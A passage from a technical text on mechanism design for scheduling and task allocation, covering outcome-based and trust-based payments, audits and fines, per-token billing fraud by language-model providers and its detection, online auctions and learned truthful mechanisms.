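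The scheduler can prevent this by waiting for the outcome before setting the payment. A provider that succeeds receives 10 minus the surplus available without it, and a provider that fails pays that surplus. C would receive 4 after a success and pay 6 after a failure. Its payment would average −1, so C would expect to lose 2 after covering its cost. An honest D receives 6 after a success and pays 4 after a failure. Its payment averages 5, so D expects to gain 2 after its cost.

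This rule comes from Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*. If V is the task's value and provider j wins, its payment is

V · μ − max over k ≠ j of (p_k · V − c_k)

where μ is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and p_k and c_k are the chances and costs that the other providers report. On average, μ equals j's real chance of success, whatever j claimed. Its expected payoff is therefore its true surplus minus the best surplus its rivals report. It wants the job only when that difference is positive, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

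Under this rule the owner ends up with 4 whether D succeeds or fails. In effect, D buys the task from her for 4 and keeps whatever the work is worth. D gains 3 with probability 0.9 and loses 7 with probability 0.1. Porter and colleagues say they don't know how to minimise this risk in general.

The rule also needs an impartial judge of whether the task succeeded. If the owner could declare a successful task a failure, she would keep a result worth 10 and collect 4 from D instead of paying it 6. She therefore has a stronger incentive to lie than in the two-stage mechanisms, where her report didn't affect her own payment.

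### Several tasks

If each task has its own separate value, the scheduler can apply the rule to each task separately. Honesty remains a dominant strategy, honest providers expect no loss, and the owner never loses money. The owner can lose money, however, when tasks are worth more together than apart.

Suppose an owner needs two pieces of work that are worth 3 together and nothing separately. Each piece has only one capable provider, and both providers always succeed at no cost. Welfare would be zero if either provider were absent, so each receives 3, and the owner pays 6 in total for work worth 3.

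A different payment rule would not prevent the owner's loss. If one provider's cost were 2 instead of zero, the efficient plan would still use it, and it would have to receive at least 2. A provider with no cost can claim a cost of 2, so it must also receive at least 2. The same is true of the other provider, so the total is at least 4. Porter and colleagues use this case to prove that any mechanism for such tasks that is efficient, truthful in dominant strategies and voluntary for the providers must sometimes give the owner an expected loss. These three properties hold if somebody else covers the loss.

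Truthfulness weakens when one task can start only after another has succeeded. In an example adapted from the paper, a finished job is worth 20. Provider E can do the first step and provider F the second, each at a cost of 1 and with a 50% chance of success. E can also attempt the whole job alone at a cost of 1, but with only a 10% chance of success. F bears its cost only if E succeeds, so splitting the job gives an expected surplus of 0.25 × 20 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, compared with 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 if E works alone.

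F is paid what the others actually gain, minus the 1 they could expect without F. It receives 18 if both steps succeed and pays 2 otherwise, for an expected gain of 2.5. But if E has exaggerated and can never complete the first step, F loses 2 every time without starting work. F would then do better to claim it always fails, so that the scheduler gives the whole job to E. So honesty is best for F only if E is honest. Porter and colleagues prove that when tasks depend on one another and are worth more together, no efficient mechanism with voluntary participation can do better than this weaker form of truthfulness.

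A scheduler that can verify costs afterwards can reduce the risk and the bill. Porter and colleagues adapt the compensation-and-bonus mechanism so that the scheduler reimburses actual costs and gives every provider, including idle ones, a small share of the welfare achieved. With a 10% share, D's bonus is 0.7 after a success and −0.3 after a failure, or 0.6 on average. C also expects 0.6 if it reports truthfully and stays idle, but only 0.4 if it lies to get the job. The owner keeps 4.8 of the surplus of 6. A 1% share would leave her almost all the surplus, but C would then lose only 0.02 by lying.

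### Combining several opinions of a provider

A provider can also be honestly wrong about its own reliability. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a company that believes the images it renders are good enough for a feature film, but the film studio disagrees. In their trust-based mechanisms, every party reports its opinion of every provider's chance of success. The scheduler combines the opinions into one figure, called trust, for example by taking a weighted average.

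This gives providers a new way to cheat, which is to criticise their rivals. In an example from the paper, a task is worth 1, neither provider has any costs, and the scheduler gives both opinions equal weight:

| | Chance that provider 1 succeeds | Chance that provider 2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Provider 1's opinion | 0.6 | 1 |
| Provider 2's opinion | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trust | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Provider 2 should get the task. If provider 1 reports that provider 2 always fails, trust in provider 2 drops to 0.3 and provider 1 wins. Under Porter and colleagues' payment, if the scheduler ignores provider 1's opinions when it calculates what would happen without provider 1, that alternative is worth 0.6. Provider 1 then gains 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 by lying, when it would have gained nothing by being honest.

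Ramchurn and colleagues solve this by paying the losers too. Every party receives the value the task actually produces, minus an amount that doesn't depend on its own reports. For losers, the scheduler also subtracts the winner's reported cost. If the fixed amount is 0.6, both providers receive 0.4 after a success and pay 0.6 after a failure, whichever of them did the work. Provider 1 now expects 0.2 if it is honest and 0.1 if it lies, so it wants the better provider to win.

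These payments can be expensive. In the example, the owner pays on average 0.4 for work worth 0.8. But the fixed amount has to be low enough that nobody expects a loss even when all the available providers are poor. If chances of success could be as low as 0.3, the scheduler would have to reduce the fixed amount to 0.3, and average payments would rise to 1, more than the work is worth. The assignment problem is also hard to solve. Ramchurn and colleagues' program could handle 50 parties and six tasks within a minute, but took hours for 70 parties and eight tasks.

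Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, find that outcome-based payments keep each party honest, provided the others are honest, only if the parties' values are "multilinear". This means that each party's value must change linearly with any one provider's chance of success when the other providers' chances stay the same, so no party may care about risk.

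Suppose the owner dislikes risk so much that a chance p of success is worth only 10p² to her. A 50% chance is then worth 2.5, so C's surplus is 1.5. A rival that always succeeds at a cost of 7 has a surplus of 3 and should win. But C can win the job by claiming a 90% chance of success. It then receives 7 if it succeeds and pays 3 if it fails, an average of 2 for work that costs it 1. C profits from the false claim because the payments are based on a value of 5 for its 50% chance, twice what that chance is worth to the owner.

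Zhao and colleagues add that the rule for combining several opinions must also be multilinear, meaning that trust changes linearly with each opinion when the others stay fixed. Weighted averages and products of the opinions meet this condition, but taking the highest or the median opinion does not.

For a single task, this second condition seems stricter than necessary, because Ramchurn and colleagues' argument works for any combining rule that gives the provider's real chance of success. A bigger practical danger is that the figure is wrong. Suppose everyone agrees that C succeeds half the time. D knows that its own chance is 90%, but C has seen a few unlucky failures by D and honestly puts it at 45%. With equal weights, trust in D is 67.5% and its surplus appears to be 3.75, just below C's 4. D can win by claiming 100%, which raises its apparent surplus to 4.25. This lie increases welfare,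 but the scheduler cannot distinguish it from a harmful one.

### When the provider controls the work

A provider that has won a task often has private control over how to carry it out. Suppose D can choose between a careful run, which costs 3 and succeeds 90% of the time, and a quick run, which costs 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. It can also do nothing. The careful run has the higher surplus, 6 rather than 5, but D will choose whatever pays it best:

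| D's choice | D's expected gain if paid 5 in advance | D's expected gain if it receives 6 or pays 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful run | 2 | 2 |
| Quick run | 4 | 1 |
| No attempt | 5 | −4 |

With outcome-based payment, D chooses the careful run because it receives 10 more for success than for failure, which equals the task's value to the owner. The difference must be at least 1 / 0.6 = 1.7 for D to attempt the task at all, since the quick run costs 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. It must be at least 2 / 0.3 = 6.7 for D to prefer the careful run, which costs 2 more than the quick run and succeeds 30 percentage points more often. A difference between 1.7 and 6.7 would stop D from skipping the task but not from choosing the quick run.

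Porter and colleagues note that many of their results hold even if providers can fail on purpose, because the scheduler would not have assigned a task if skipping it increased total welfare. The exception is a job with dependent steps, where a provider might deliberately fail an early step to avoid the cost of the later ones. They don't know how to extend their mechanism to that case.

The scheduler can discourage stalling in the same way. If the result is worth 10 today and 9 tomorrow, the payment for success should fall by 1 overnight. D will then delay only if waiting saves it more than 1, in which case the delay is efficient.

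The reasoning also extends to markets that run for many periods under the 2011 mechanism by Nath and colleagues. If a provider secretly overworks its machines today and has less capacity tomorrow, its total payoff changes by the same amount as total welfare, so it has no reason to depart from the efficient plan. This holds only if its secret choices don't affect the other parties' future states. If D's shortcuts damage a network that C needs tomorrow, the scheduler also calculates a lower value for what the others could achieve without D, so D doesn't bear the loss.

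### Audits, fines and duplicate work

Outcome-based payment fails if nobody can see the outcome. A provider asked to analyse a large data set can return an invented number, and the scheduler may be unable to detect this without repeating the analysis.

Suppose the scheduler pays p for a result that costs c to compute, while a made-up result costs nothing. It audits a random share a of the results by repeating the work. A provider that it catches cheating loses the payment and also pays a fine F. An honest provider earns p − c, and a cheat earns (1 − a)p − aF on average. Honesty is at least as good if

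F ≥ c/a − p

With a payment of 4 and a cost of 3, the smallest fines are as follows:

| Share of results audited | Smallest fine | Average cost of audits per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 8 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 0 | 2.25 |

Auditing fewer results saves work but requires a larger fine, which the provider must be able to pay. On the open internet, a provider can abandon its account to avoid the fine, so the scheduler has to hold a deposit. If providers can't afford a deposit larger than L, the scheduler must audit at least c / (p + L) of the results. With a maximum deposit of 2, for example, it must audit at least half.

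False alarms reduce what honest providers earn. As Boniardi and colleagues explained, two honest graphics processors can return slightly different answers to the same job. Suppose an audit always catches a false result but also rejects a share f of honest ones. The fine then has to be larger to deter cheating, and honest providers sometimes pay it. With the smallest fine that deters cheating, an honest provider's average gain is p − c/(1 − f). If f is 20%, this is 4 − 3.75 = 0.25, compared with 1 without false alarms, and at 25% it is zero. The audit rate doesn't appear in the formula, so to raise the gain the scheduler has to pay more or find a test that rejects fewer honest results.

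The scheduler can send the same job to two providers and compare the results instead of doing the audits itself. It will catch every false result if it does this for every job, uses a third run to settle disagreements and can rely on the second provider to be honest. It then needs no fine, because a provider that cheats loses a payment of 4 to save a cost of 3. But the scheduler pays for all the work at least twice, and two colluding providers, or one provider with two accounts, can return the same false answer.

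To save money, the scheduler can duplicate only a fraction a of jobs, without telling the providers which. If the second provider is always honest, the chance of catching a cheat is a, and the smallest fine that deters cheating is c/a − p, where c is the cost of doing the job and p is the payment. If the second provider is honest only with probability h, the chance of catching a cheat falls to ah, and the smallest fine rises to c/(ah) − p. For example, with c = 3, p = 4, a quarter of jobs duplicated and h = 80%, the fine rises from 8 to 11.

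Checking is much cheaper if a job consists of many independent pieces. Suppose a job has 1,000 equal pieces, and the scheduler repeats one at random after the provider has submitted all its answers. A provider that fakes a share x of the pieces saves 3x, but it has a chance x of losing the whole payment of 4, an expected loss of 4x. Cheating is therefore unprofitable however many pieces the provider fakes, even without a fine, and the check costs only 0.003 per job. The check works less well for a long calculation in which every step depends on the last, unless the provider also has to submit the intermediate results.

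### Language-model providers that overstate their bills

Customers of language-model services face a similar problem with the quantity they are billed for. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers usually charge a fixed price per token. The customer sees the text but not how the model produced it.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that charging per token rewards false reports. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four and charges twice as much. The text is the same either way, so the customer cannot tell. Competition can make the problem worse. A provider that cuts its price per token by 20% and overstates its token count by 25% earns as much per answer as an honest rival, but looks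 cheaper.

Requiring providers to publish the probability of each token would let customers challenge implausible claims. The paper proves that finding the longest plausible set of tokens for a text is NP-hard, so no known fast method always finds it. But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. With a small Llama model set to write unusually varied text, a provider using a simple method could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens. With two narrower ranges, the overcharge fell to 1.8% and 0.28%. The extra revenue could exceed the cost of checking that the false reports were plausible.

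Charging by the character removes the incentive. Any two ways of dividing the same text must cost the same, and one way is to divide it into single characters, so the price of a text must equal the sum of its characters' prices. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that no other kind of pricing removes the incentive if the price of a text is the sum of separate prices for its tokens. At 0.25 per character, "Damascus" costs 2 however the provider divides it.

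A provider that switches to charging per character can keep its average profit margin by setting the price at its old price per token times the average number of tokens per character. But its margin will vary between answers. For the Llama model, the provider made a profit on 92% to 94% of answers. It lost money on texts with few characters per token, which were often in languages other than English. Providers might therefore avoid customers who need such texts or charge them more. Charging per character would also reward providers for developing models that use fewer tokens.

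Where per-token pricing remains, an outside auditor can look for overcharging. A follow-up paper, *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), describes an auditor who compares each reported token count with an estimate of the average number the model would use for the same text. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by 1 + λE, where E is the reported count minus the estimate and λ is a small weight. If the provider is honest, the score does not tend to rise. The auditor flags the provider once the score passes 20, which limits the chance of a false accusation to 5%.

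With λ at 0.07, as in the test on the Llama model, a steady excess of one token per answer would take the score past 20 after 45 answers. In simulations, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one. However, the auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which owners of proprietary models may refuse to share unless regulators require it.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later examined three auditing methods, including this one, in *Token Inflation*. They found that dishonest providers could defeat all three because the audits relied on evidence the providers controlled.

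A provider can also report the count correctly but make the model write more. Charging by the character doesn't prevent this, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such padding that needs no access to the model. The auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with added text that encourages a longer answer. The added text makes a normal service write much more, but a service that already pads its answers can't lengthen them much. On four open models, the test had an average detection rate of 85.1% and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services. It also flagged seven of 15 real services. Those seven weren't necessarily cheating, because a provider may encourage long answers believing that customers prefer them. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed lengthening as inflation,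 whatever the motive.

Bills are even harder to check when a software agent makes many calls through a broker, which chooses a provider for each one. The broker can charge for one genuine call twice and leave out another, and each receipt will still look valid. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose TokenProv, a system in which both sides sign a record whenever a call passes from one company to the next. An auditor then matches every call that a provider accepted with exactly one receipt.

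The provider can show that the token counts are correct by running the model on secure hardware that certifies them. Or it can commit to its records at the time of the call and produce a mathematical proof only if an auditor asks. In a test with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to less than 0.01 seconds. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds in the experiments. Even a perfect record would confirm only that the model produced the tokens, not that the customer needed such a long answer.

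## Deciding without a known model of the future

The dynamic pivot mechanism needs the probability of every future state, and few schedulers have it. They can't predict exactly which jobs will arrive in the next hour, and they have to estimate how machines and workloads change. A scheduler can instead use a rule that guarantees a reasonable result whatever arrives, or it can learn from data. Both approaches can give owners new ways to lie, such as submitting a job late or distorting the data from which the scheduler learns.

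### When jobs arrive unannounced

Suppose a server can run one job per slot, and a job is worth the same whenever it runs, as long as it meets its deadline. In slot 1, two owners submit jobs worth 10 and 8, and both jobs can wait until slot 2. In slot 2, a third owner submits a job worth 6 that must run immediately. If the scheduler holds a second-price auction in every slot and everyone bids honestly, the job worth 10 runs first and its owner pays 8. The job worth 8 runs next, and its owner pays 6.

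The first owner is better off holding her job back until slot 2. The job worth 8 then runs in slot 1 for free, and she outbids the job worth 6 in slot 2, paying 6 instead of the 8 she would have paid in slot 1. A single second-price auction is truthful because a bidder can't affect the price she faces, but here she can affect it by choosing which auction to enter. *Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007) gives an example with the same structure.

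Waiting does no harm in this case, since the same two jobs run. But the first owner is guessing about slot 2. If the new job is worth 12, she loses the slot to it, and welfare is 8 + 12 = 20 instead of 10 + 12 = 22.

The remedy is to change only the prices. The scheduler still runs the most valuable waiting job in every slot, but each owner pays a threshold, the lowest value she could have reported and still had her job run before its deadline. The first owner could have bid just over 6, lost slot 1 and won slot 2, so she pays 6 whether she submits her job at once or waits. The owner of the job worth 8 also pays 6.

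This works because the rule is monotone, meaning that a job that runs would also have run with a higher value, an earlier arrival or a later deadline. Shortening the window in which a job can run therefore never lowers its threshold. In *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods*, Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2005) proved that, for jobs of equal length, suitable payments can make honesty a dominant strategy if and only if the rule is monotone. They assumed that an owner can't report an earlier arrival or a later deadline than the real one.

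An owner usually can't claim an earlier arrival, because she can't submit a job before she has it. The truthfulness proof in *Truth and Regret in Online Scheduling* (2017) assumes this too. A later deadline is easier to claim. Suppose the job worth 10 actually has to finish in slot 1. Its owner should pay 8, because she would lose that slot to her rival if she bid any less. If she claims she can wait until slot 2, her job still runs first and she pays only 6.

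The scheduler can stop an owner from reporting a deadline later than her true one by holding back the output until the reported deadline, when it is worthless to her. Parkes proves that if owners can claim any deadline they like, no deterministic truthful auction with voluntary participation can guarantee a fixed share of the best possible welfare.

Owners can also lie about how long a job will take or how much memory it needs. *Truthful Online Scheduling with Commitments* (2015) extends the monotonicity condition to duration, so that a longer reported job is never easier to schedule. Together, the rules deter these lies:

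| Lie | Why it doesn't pay |
|---|---|
| A higher or lower value | The charge doesn't depend on the reported value |
| A later arrival or an earlier deadline | A shorter window never lowers the charge |
| A later deadline | The scheduler holds back the result until then |
| A longer duration or a larger demand | A bigger request never lowers the charge |
| A shorter duration or a smaller demand | The job can't finish, and the owner still pays |

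A threshold price can depend on bids that arrive after the job has run. Cole, Dobzinski and Fleischer object in *Prompt Mechanisms for Online Auctions* that a winner may learn what it owes only when it departs. A lab with a fixed budget might not be able to commit to a second job until it knows the price of the first.

### Comparing the rule with perfect foresight

Without probabilities for future arrivals, researchers usually compare an online rule with a planner who knows every arrival in advance. For jobs that each take one slot, Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that a greedy rule, which always runs the most valuable waiting job, achieves at least half of that planner's welfare. If the planner runs a job that the greedy rule never runs, that job was waiting in the slot where the planner ran it, so the greedy rule must have used the slot for a job worth at least as much. The missed jobs are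 therefore worth no more in total than the jobs the greedy rule runs. The planner's other jobs are also run by the greedy rule, so the planner's welfare is at most twice the greedy rule's.

The greedy rule can achieve close to half of the best possible total value. If a patient job worth 10 and an urgent job worth 9 arrive together and no job arrives in the next slot, the rule runs the patient job, loses the urgent one and gets 10 out of a possible 19.

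No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee more than half of the best welfare. Suppose that jobs worth 11 and 10 arrive together. If only one is urgent, a scheduler must run it first and the other second to achieve more than 11/21 of the best welfare. Either owner can therefore get slot 1 by claiming that her job is urgent. Now suppose both jobs can wait, but an extremely valuable job arrives in slot 2 and must run there. Only one of the original jobs can run, and the owner of the other would have gained by claiming urgency. As the two values get closer, the limit of 11/21 falls towards one half. Parkes notes that an algorithm that ignores incentives can guarantee about 62%.

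The guarantees are weaker when jobs can arrive in the middle of a slot. In one mechanism from Hajiaghayi and colleagues, every job takes an hour, and the scheduler may interrupt a running job, which must then restart from the beginning. To limit interruptions, the scheduler multiplies the running job's value by 2 to the power of the fraction completed. A job worth 10 that is half done counts as 14.1, so a new job worth 13 has to wait but one worth 15 takes over. This mechanism guarantees at least 20% of the best possible welfare.

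If jobs also differ in length, the guarantee depends on how widely their value per hour varies. Let k be the highest value per hour divided by the lowest. Ryan Porter found a deterministic truthful mechanism that guarantees a share of 1 / ((1 + √k)² + 1), and proved that no other can guarantee more. This share is 20% when k = 1, 10% when k = 4 and less than 1% when k = 100.

These figures are for the worst possible sequence of jobs, and a real workload is likely to be much easier. If the scheduler knows how likely different arrivals are, it can plan for the average instead. Parkes and Singh, in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, treat arrivals as part of a Markov decision process and maximise expected total value. Under their mechanism, honesty is an owner's best choice only on average, and only if the other owners are honest.

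### Learning which jobs to accept

A scheduler with plenty of past data but no explicit model can train a neural network to decide which jobs to accept. However, an ordinary network may accept a job when its reported length is five hours and reject the same job when its reported length is four. The owner of a four-hour job would then misreport it as five.

*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a network designed so that it can't do this. One task arrives per slot, with a private value, duration and demand for each type of resource. The scheduler must accept or reject it immediately, and the decision is final. The network estimates how much more total value the scheduler can expect from accepting the task than from rejecting it, and the scheduler accepts if the difference is zero or positive.

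The network computes groups of linear scores that always rise with the reported value and fall with the reported duration and demand, because training can change the size of the weights but not their signs. It then takes a smoothed maximum within each group and a smoothed minimum across the groups. Both operations preserve these directions, so the final score also rises with value and falls with duration and demand. The owner doesn't report the time or the amount of free capacity, so these enter through a separate part of the network without the sign restrictions.

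The charge is the task's threshold. No formula gives this number, so the scheduler searches for it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. After 25 halvings, a range that started as 0 to 24 is less than a millionth wide.

Even such small errors could break the guarantee, because the mechanism might charge slightly less for a longer task than for a shorter one. In an example with a deliberately coarse search, the exact thresholds are 5.000 for a two-slot task and 5.004 for a three-slot task, but the search returns 5.010 and 5.004. The mechanism therefore adds a tiny surcharge that grows with the size of the request. In the example, the surcharge restores the correct order by raising the charges to 5.030 and 5.034.

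With these two parts, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for resource owners, however well the network has learned. A badly trained network still wastes capacity.

### How the learned rule performed

An earlier truthful learner, which Stein developed with a different team in 2020, used a single linear score. Dehghan and colleagues built their main test around a case that a linear score can't handle. High-value tasks of type A need resources 1 and 2 together, while low-value tasks of type C need only resource 1. Likewise, high-value type B tasks need resources 3 and 4, and low-value type D tasks need only resource 4.

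When resource 2 is busy, no A task can start, so the scheduler may as well accept a C task. When resource 2 is free, the scheduler should often keep resource 1 available for an A task. A busy resource 2 must therefore count more than a busy resource 3 in decisions about C, and less in decisions about D. A linear score can't meet both requirements because it has only one weight for each resource.

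In this "partner" test, A and B tasks were worth 24 and lasted six slots, and C and D tasks were worth 6 and lasted 12 slots. Four other tests varied the number of resources and the mix of tasks. The researchers trained the network on 8,000 simulated runs, repeated the training five times and evaluated the results on 200 runs. The table shows welfare as a percentage of what a planner with perfect foresight could achieve, or of an upper limit on that amount.

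| Rule | Partner | Small | Large | Continuous | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 97.8 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 81.2 | 95.3 |
| Linear learner | 93.8 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 79.2 | 95.9 |
| Hand-written rule | 97.3 | 100 | 96.0 | 79.1 | 93.6 |
| Fixed price per unit of machine time | 89.0 | 62.5 | 76.4 | 82.1 | 95.4 |
| First come, first served | 89.0 | 41.7 | 55.9 | 77.0 | 74.1 |

The network clearly beat the linear learner in the partner test, but in other tests the simpler rules often did as well or better. The hand-written rule accepts a cheap task if the partner resource is busy or its own resource is plentiful. It came within half a percentage point of the network in the partner test and beat it in the "small" and "large" tests. The comparison somewhat favors the hand-written rule and the fixed price, because the researchers tuned both on the runs used to score them. Still,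 a designer who understands the workload should try a simple rule first.

Training the network on the partner test took 6.5 hours, compared with 51 seconds for the linear learner. The researchers also trained the network to copy the hand-written rule's decisions. This took 261 seconds, excluding the time needed to find the rule, and achieved 97.5%. The copied rule doesn't have to be truthful, because the network's structure and the threshold charges provide the incentives.

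Owners could keep little of the welfare even when it was high. In the partner test, the network charged them more than 94% of it, while the linear learner charged about a third. Every task was worth either 24 or 6, so many different thresholds would have produced the same decisions. Labs that only want to share a server would prefer the lower thresholds because they would pay less.

The guarantee covers value, duration and demand but not arrival time, which the model assumes the scheduler can observe. This assumption is reasonable for an electric car at a charging point, but a lab can easily hold back a job until the cluster is quieter. The model also assumes that each owner submits only one task. If the scheduler retrained the network every month on the latest reports, a regular customer could lie this month to lower her charges next month.

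### Learning a dynamic VCG mechanism

A seller who deals repeatedly with the same parties needs more than an admission rule. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a seller who holds a series of auctions in a changing market. The seller knows the possible market states and allocations, but not how likely one state is to follow another, what any allocation is worth to the bidders, or what commission he will earn. The bidders may learn the value of an allocation only after they receive it.

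If the seller knew all this, he could choose the plan with the highest average welfare and base VCG charges on long-run averages. Truthful reporting would then be a dominant strategy. The learning algorithm is meant to approximate this mechanism while the auctions are running, in a market that never resets to a known starting point.

The algorithm works in episodes that become longer. In the short first phase of each episode, the seller uses a new plan and charges nothing, so that the market can settle into the pattern this plan produces. In the second phase, he keeps the plan but charges fixed prices. Bidders report what each allocation was worth to them in both phases. At the end of the episode, the seller updates his estimates of the values and of the probabilities of moving between states, then computes the next plan and prices.

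Learning the prices is harder than learning the plan. To charge bidder 1 correctly, the seller must know what the other bidders could achieve under the best plan without her, but he never runs that plan. He therefore chooses allocations partly at random, so that every allocation has at least a small chance in every state. With high probability, he then tries every combination of state and allocation at least once per episode.

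The seller chooses the plan using optimistic estimates of the bidders' values. To set a bidder's price, he uses a high estimate of what the others could get without her and a low estimate of what they get with her, so he tends to overcharge slightly. Leon and Etesami also describe a version that tends to undercharge.

### How long the learning takes

Regret is the total shortfall compared with a mechanism that knew the model from the start. After T rounds, regret in welfare, in the seller's revenue and in the bidders' payoffs grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, if the seller knows T in advance and sets the amount of random exploration accordingly. In episode k, the charging phase lasts roughly √k rounds and the average error is roughly 1/√k, so each episode adds about the same regret. T rounds contain about T^(2/3) episodes, which gives the bound.

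Ignoring constants, a total shortfall that grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds averages 0.1 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. Researchers had already proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in simpler settings.

However, the constants grow with the number of market states. The theorem assumes that every state can follow every other state in a single round with some minimum probability. With S states, that minimum can't exceed 1/S. With A possible allocations, no more than 1/(SA) of the rounds can be guaranteed for every combination of state and allocation. With these limits, the bound is no better than the trivial one until T exceeds about S^3.5 × A, even ignoring the remaining constants and logarithms.

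Suppose several parties compete for one slot, each party has three possible states, and the market state is the combination of their states. With three parties, the guarantee becomes useful after about 300,000 rounds. With ten, it takes about 5 × 10^17 rounds, or nearly a trillion years at one round per minute. The algorithm may learn much faster than the guarantee implies, but a designer of a large system would have to find a simpler structure first. For example, if only one job runs at a time and waiting jobs don't change, the designer can use the Gittins index, which doesn't require computing over the joint states.

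Truthfulness is only approximate while the algorithm learns. Leon and Etesami prove that the average gain per round from lying falls to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The total gain can still grow as fast as T^(2/3), so over a million rounds a bidder might gain on the order of 10,000 times the most that one allocation can be worth to her. The proof also assumes that the other bidders' reports depend only on the current state and allocation, so it doesn't cover a market in which several bidders adapt their lies to one another. The guarantee that honest bidders won't lose by participating is approximate in the same sense, so an honest bidder may lose money early on.

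### Why bidders distort early data

Bidders have the most to gain from lying when the scheduler uses current reports to set future prices. Suppose it observes a lab for ten free rounds, then charges 70% of the lab's average reported value in each of the next 90. An honest lab with jobs worth 10 would pay 7 per round and gain 270 over the 90 rounds. If it reported 5 during the free rounds, it would pay 3.5 per round and gain 585.

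Setting a party's price only from other parties' reports removes this direct incentive, but she may still be able to influence which reports the scheduler uses. In an example adapted from Parkes, a scheduler has one block of machine time and expects six bids. It sets the price at the higher of the first two bids, then sells at that price to the first later bidder who offers more. The first four bids are 6, 2, 4 and 8, so the price is 6 and the fourth bidder buys the block. If the first bidder instead waits and bids right after the bids of 2 and 4, the price is 4 and she buys the block.

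The solution is to give the early bidders a chance to win. When the learning phase ends, the scheduler offers the block to the highest bidder so far, if she is still there, at the second-highest bid. The first bidder then gets the block for 2 by bidding at once, so she has no reason to wait. However, the block goes to a bidder who values it at 6 instead of one who values it at 8.

In a learned VCG mechanism, a bidder's reports help determine the plan, and the plan determines what the seller learns about everyone else. Leon and Etesami warn that a dishonest bidder can steer the market into a bad set of states, and that many rounds may pass before the algorithm detects this and recovers. An algorithm that restarted from the same state each day would limit the damage to one day. Random exploration helps because the seller keeps collecting data on every allocation, whatever the bidder reports,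 but it requires the seller to knowingly choose some poor allocations.

### Searching for the most profitable lie

If a learned mechanism has no proof of truthfulness, or if its code might not match the proof, the designer can test it by searching for lies:

1. Freeze the mechanism, and save several earlier versions from its training as well.
2. Draw a random sample of situations from simulated or past runs, including busy periods. Give each party a known true state.
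3. Calculate the party's payoff from an honest report, then from a wide range of false ones. Always use the true state to work out what the party actually gains.
4. Repeat the search more finely around the best lie.
5. Report the share of situations with a profitable lie, the average gain and the largest gain. Also report welfare, charges and the share of tasks accepted.

Dehghan and colleagues ran a search of this kind on their own network and on two others, one with no restrictions and one monotone only in the reported value. They tried the true value and 21 evenly spaced ones, combined with false durations or a false demand for one resource. In the partner test, the search found profitable lies in 43% of situations for the worst training version of the unrestricted network, and in 29% for the network monotone only in value. The average gains were as high as 35% and 22% of the largest possible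 task value, respectively. The search never found a profitable lie against their own network, as the proof predicts.

After training, the comparison networks also showed no gain from lying. But the unrestricted network had learned to accept every task that fitted and charge nothing, so owners had nothing to gain by lying. It did no better than first come, first served. Zero gain from lying is therefore hard to interpret without the figures for welfare and charges.

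A search can also miss lies between the values it tries. With a maximum value of 24, the 21 values are 1.2 apart and include 6.0 and 7.2, so the search would usually miss a discount that a faulty mechanism gave for reports between 6.5 and 7. It does not test several false demands at once, late arrivals, or lies that two owners coordinate.

Sampling adds further uncertainty. If the designer checks 300 random situations and finds no profitable lie, the designer can be 95% confident that the search would find one in at most about 1% of situations. This estimate applies only to situations like those in the sample, and a new kind of workload may produce different ones.

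Testing a mechanism with its learning frozen misses any lie that benefits the liar later by changing what the mechanism learns. To find such lies, the designer must rerun the whole learning process with one party lying from the start and compare that party's total payoff with its total in an honest run. With 21 possible reports per round, there are about 17 trillion sequences of reports over ten rounds, so the designer can't try them all. She can train a software bidder to look for profitable sequences, but if it finds none, it may have learned badly.

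## Covering deficits and allocating without money

A mechanism can be efficient and truthful and still lose money on every task. In the running example, provider A has 80% free capacity and provider B has 50%. Under two-stage payments, the owner pays 3 and A receives 5, so the scheduler has to cover the difference of 2.

When everyone is honest, each party gains its marginal contribution, so the deficit is the sum of these contributions minus welfare. The owner contributes the whole surplus of 5, because there is no task without her, and A contributes 2. Their gains total 7 and the surplus is 5, so the deficit is 2. It would be zero if B were as good as A, and 5 if B didn't exist. In the two-period version, where both providers recover when they rest, the deficit in today's terms is 7.4 and welfare is 10.4.

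When labs share a server, their jobs delay one another, so the dynamic pivot mechanism by Bergemann and Välimäki leaves the scheduler with a surplus. Owners and providers, by contrast, need each other. If either side leaves, the whole gain can disappear, so the formula may credit the same gain to both and leave a deficit.

The deficit also depends on both sides having private information. If the scheduler could measure A's result and knew what it was worth to the owner, it could charge her the 5 that A receives, and she would still gain 3. But if the charge depended on her report of the value, she would report less than 8 to pay less.

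### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

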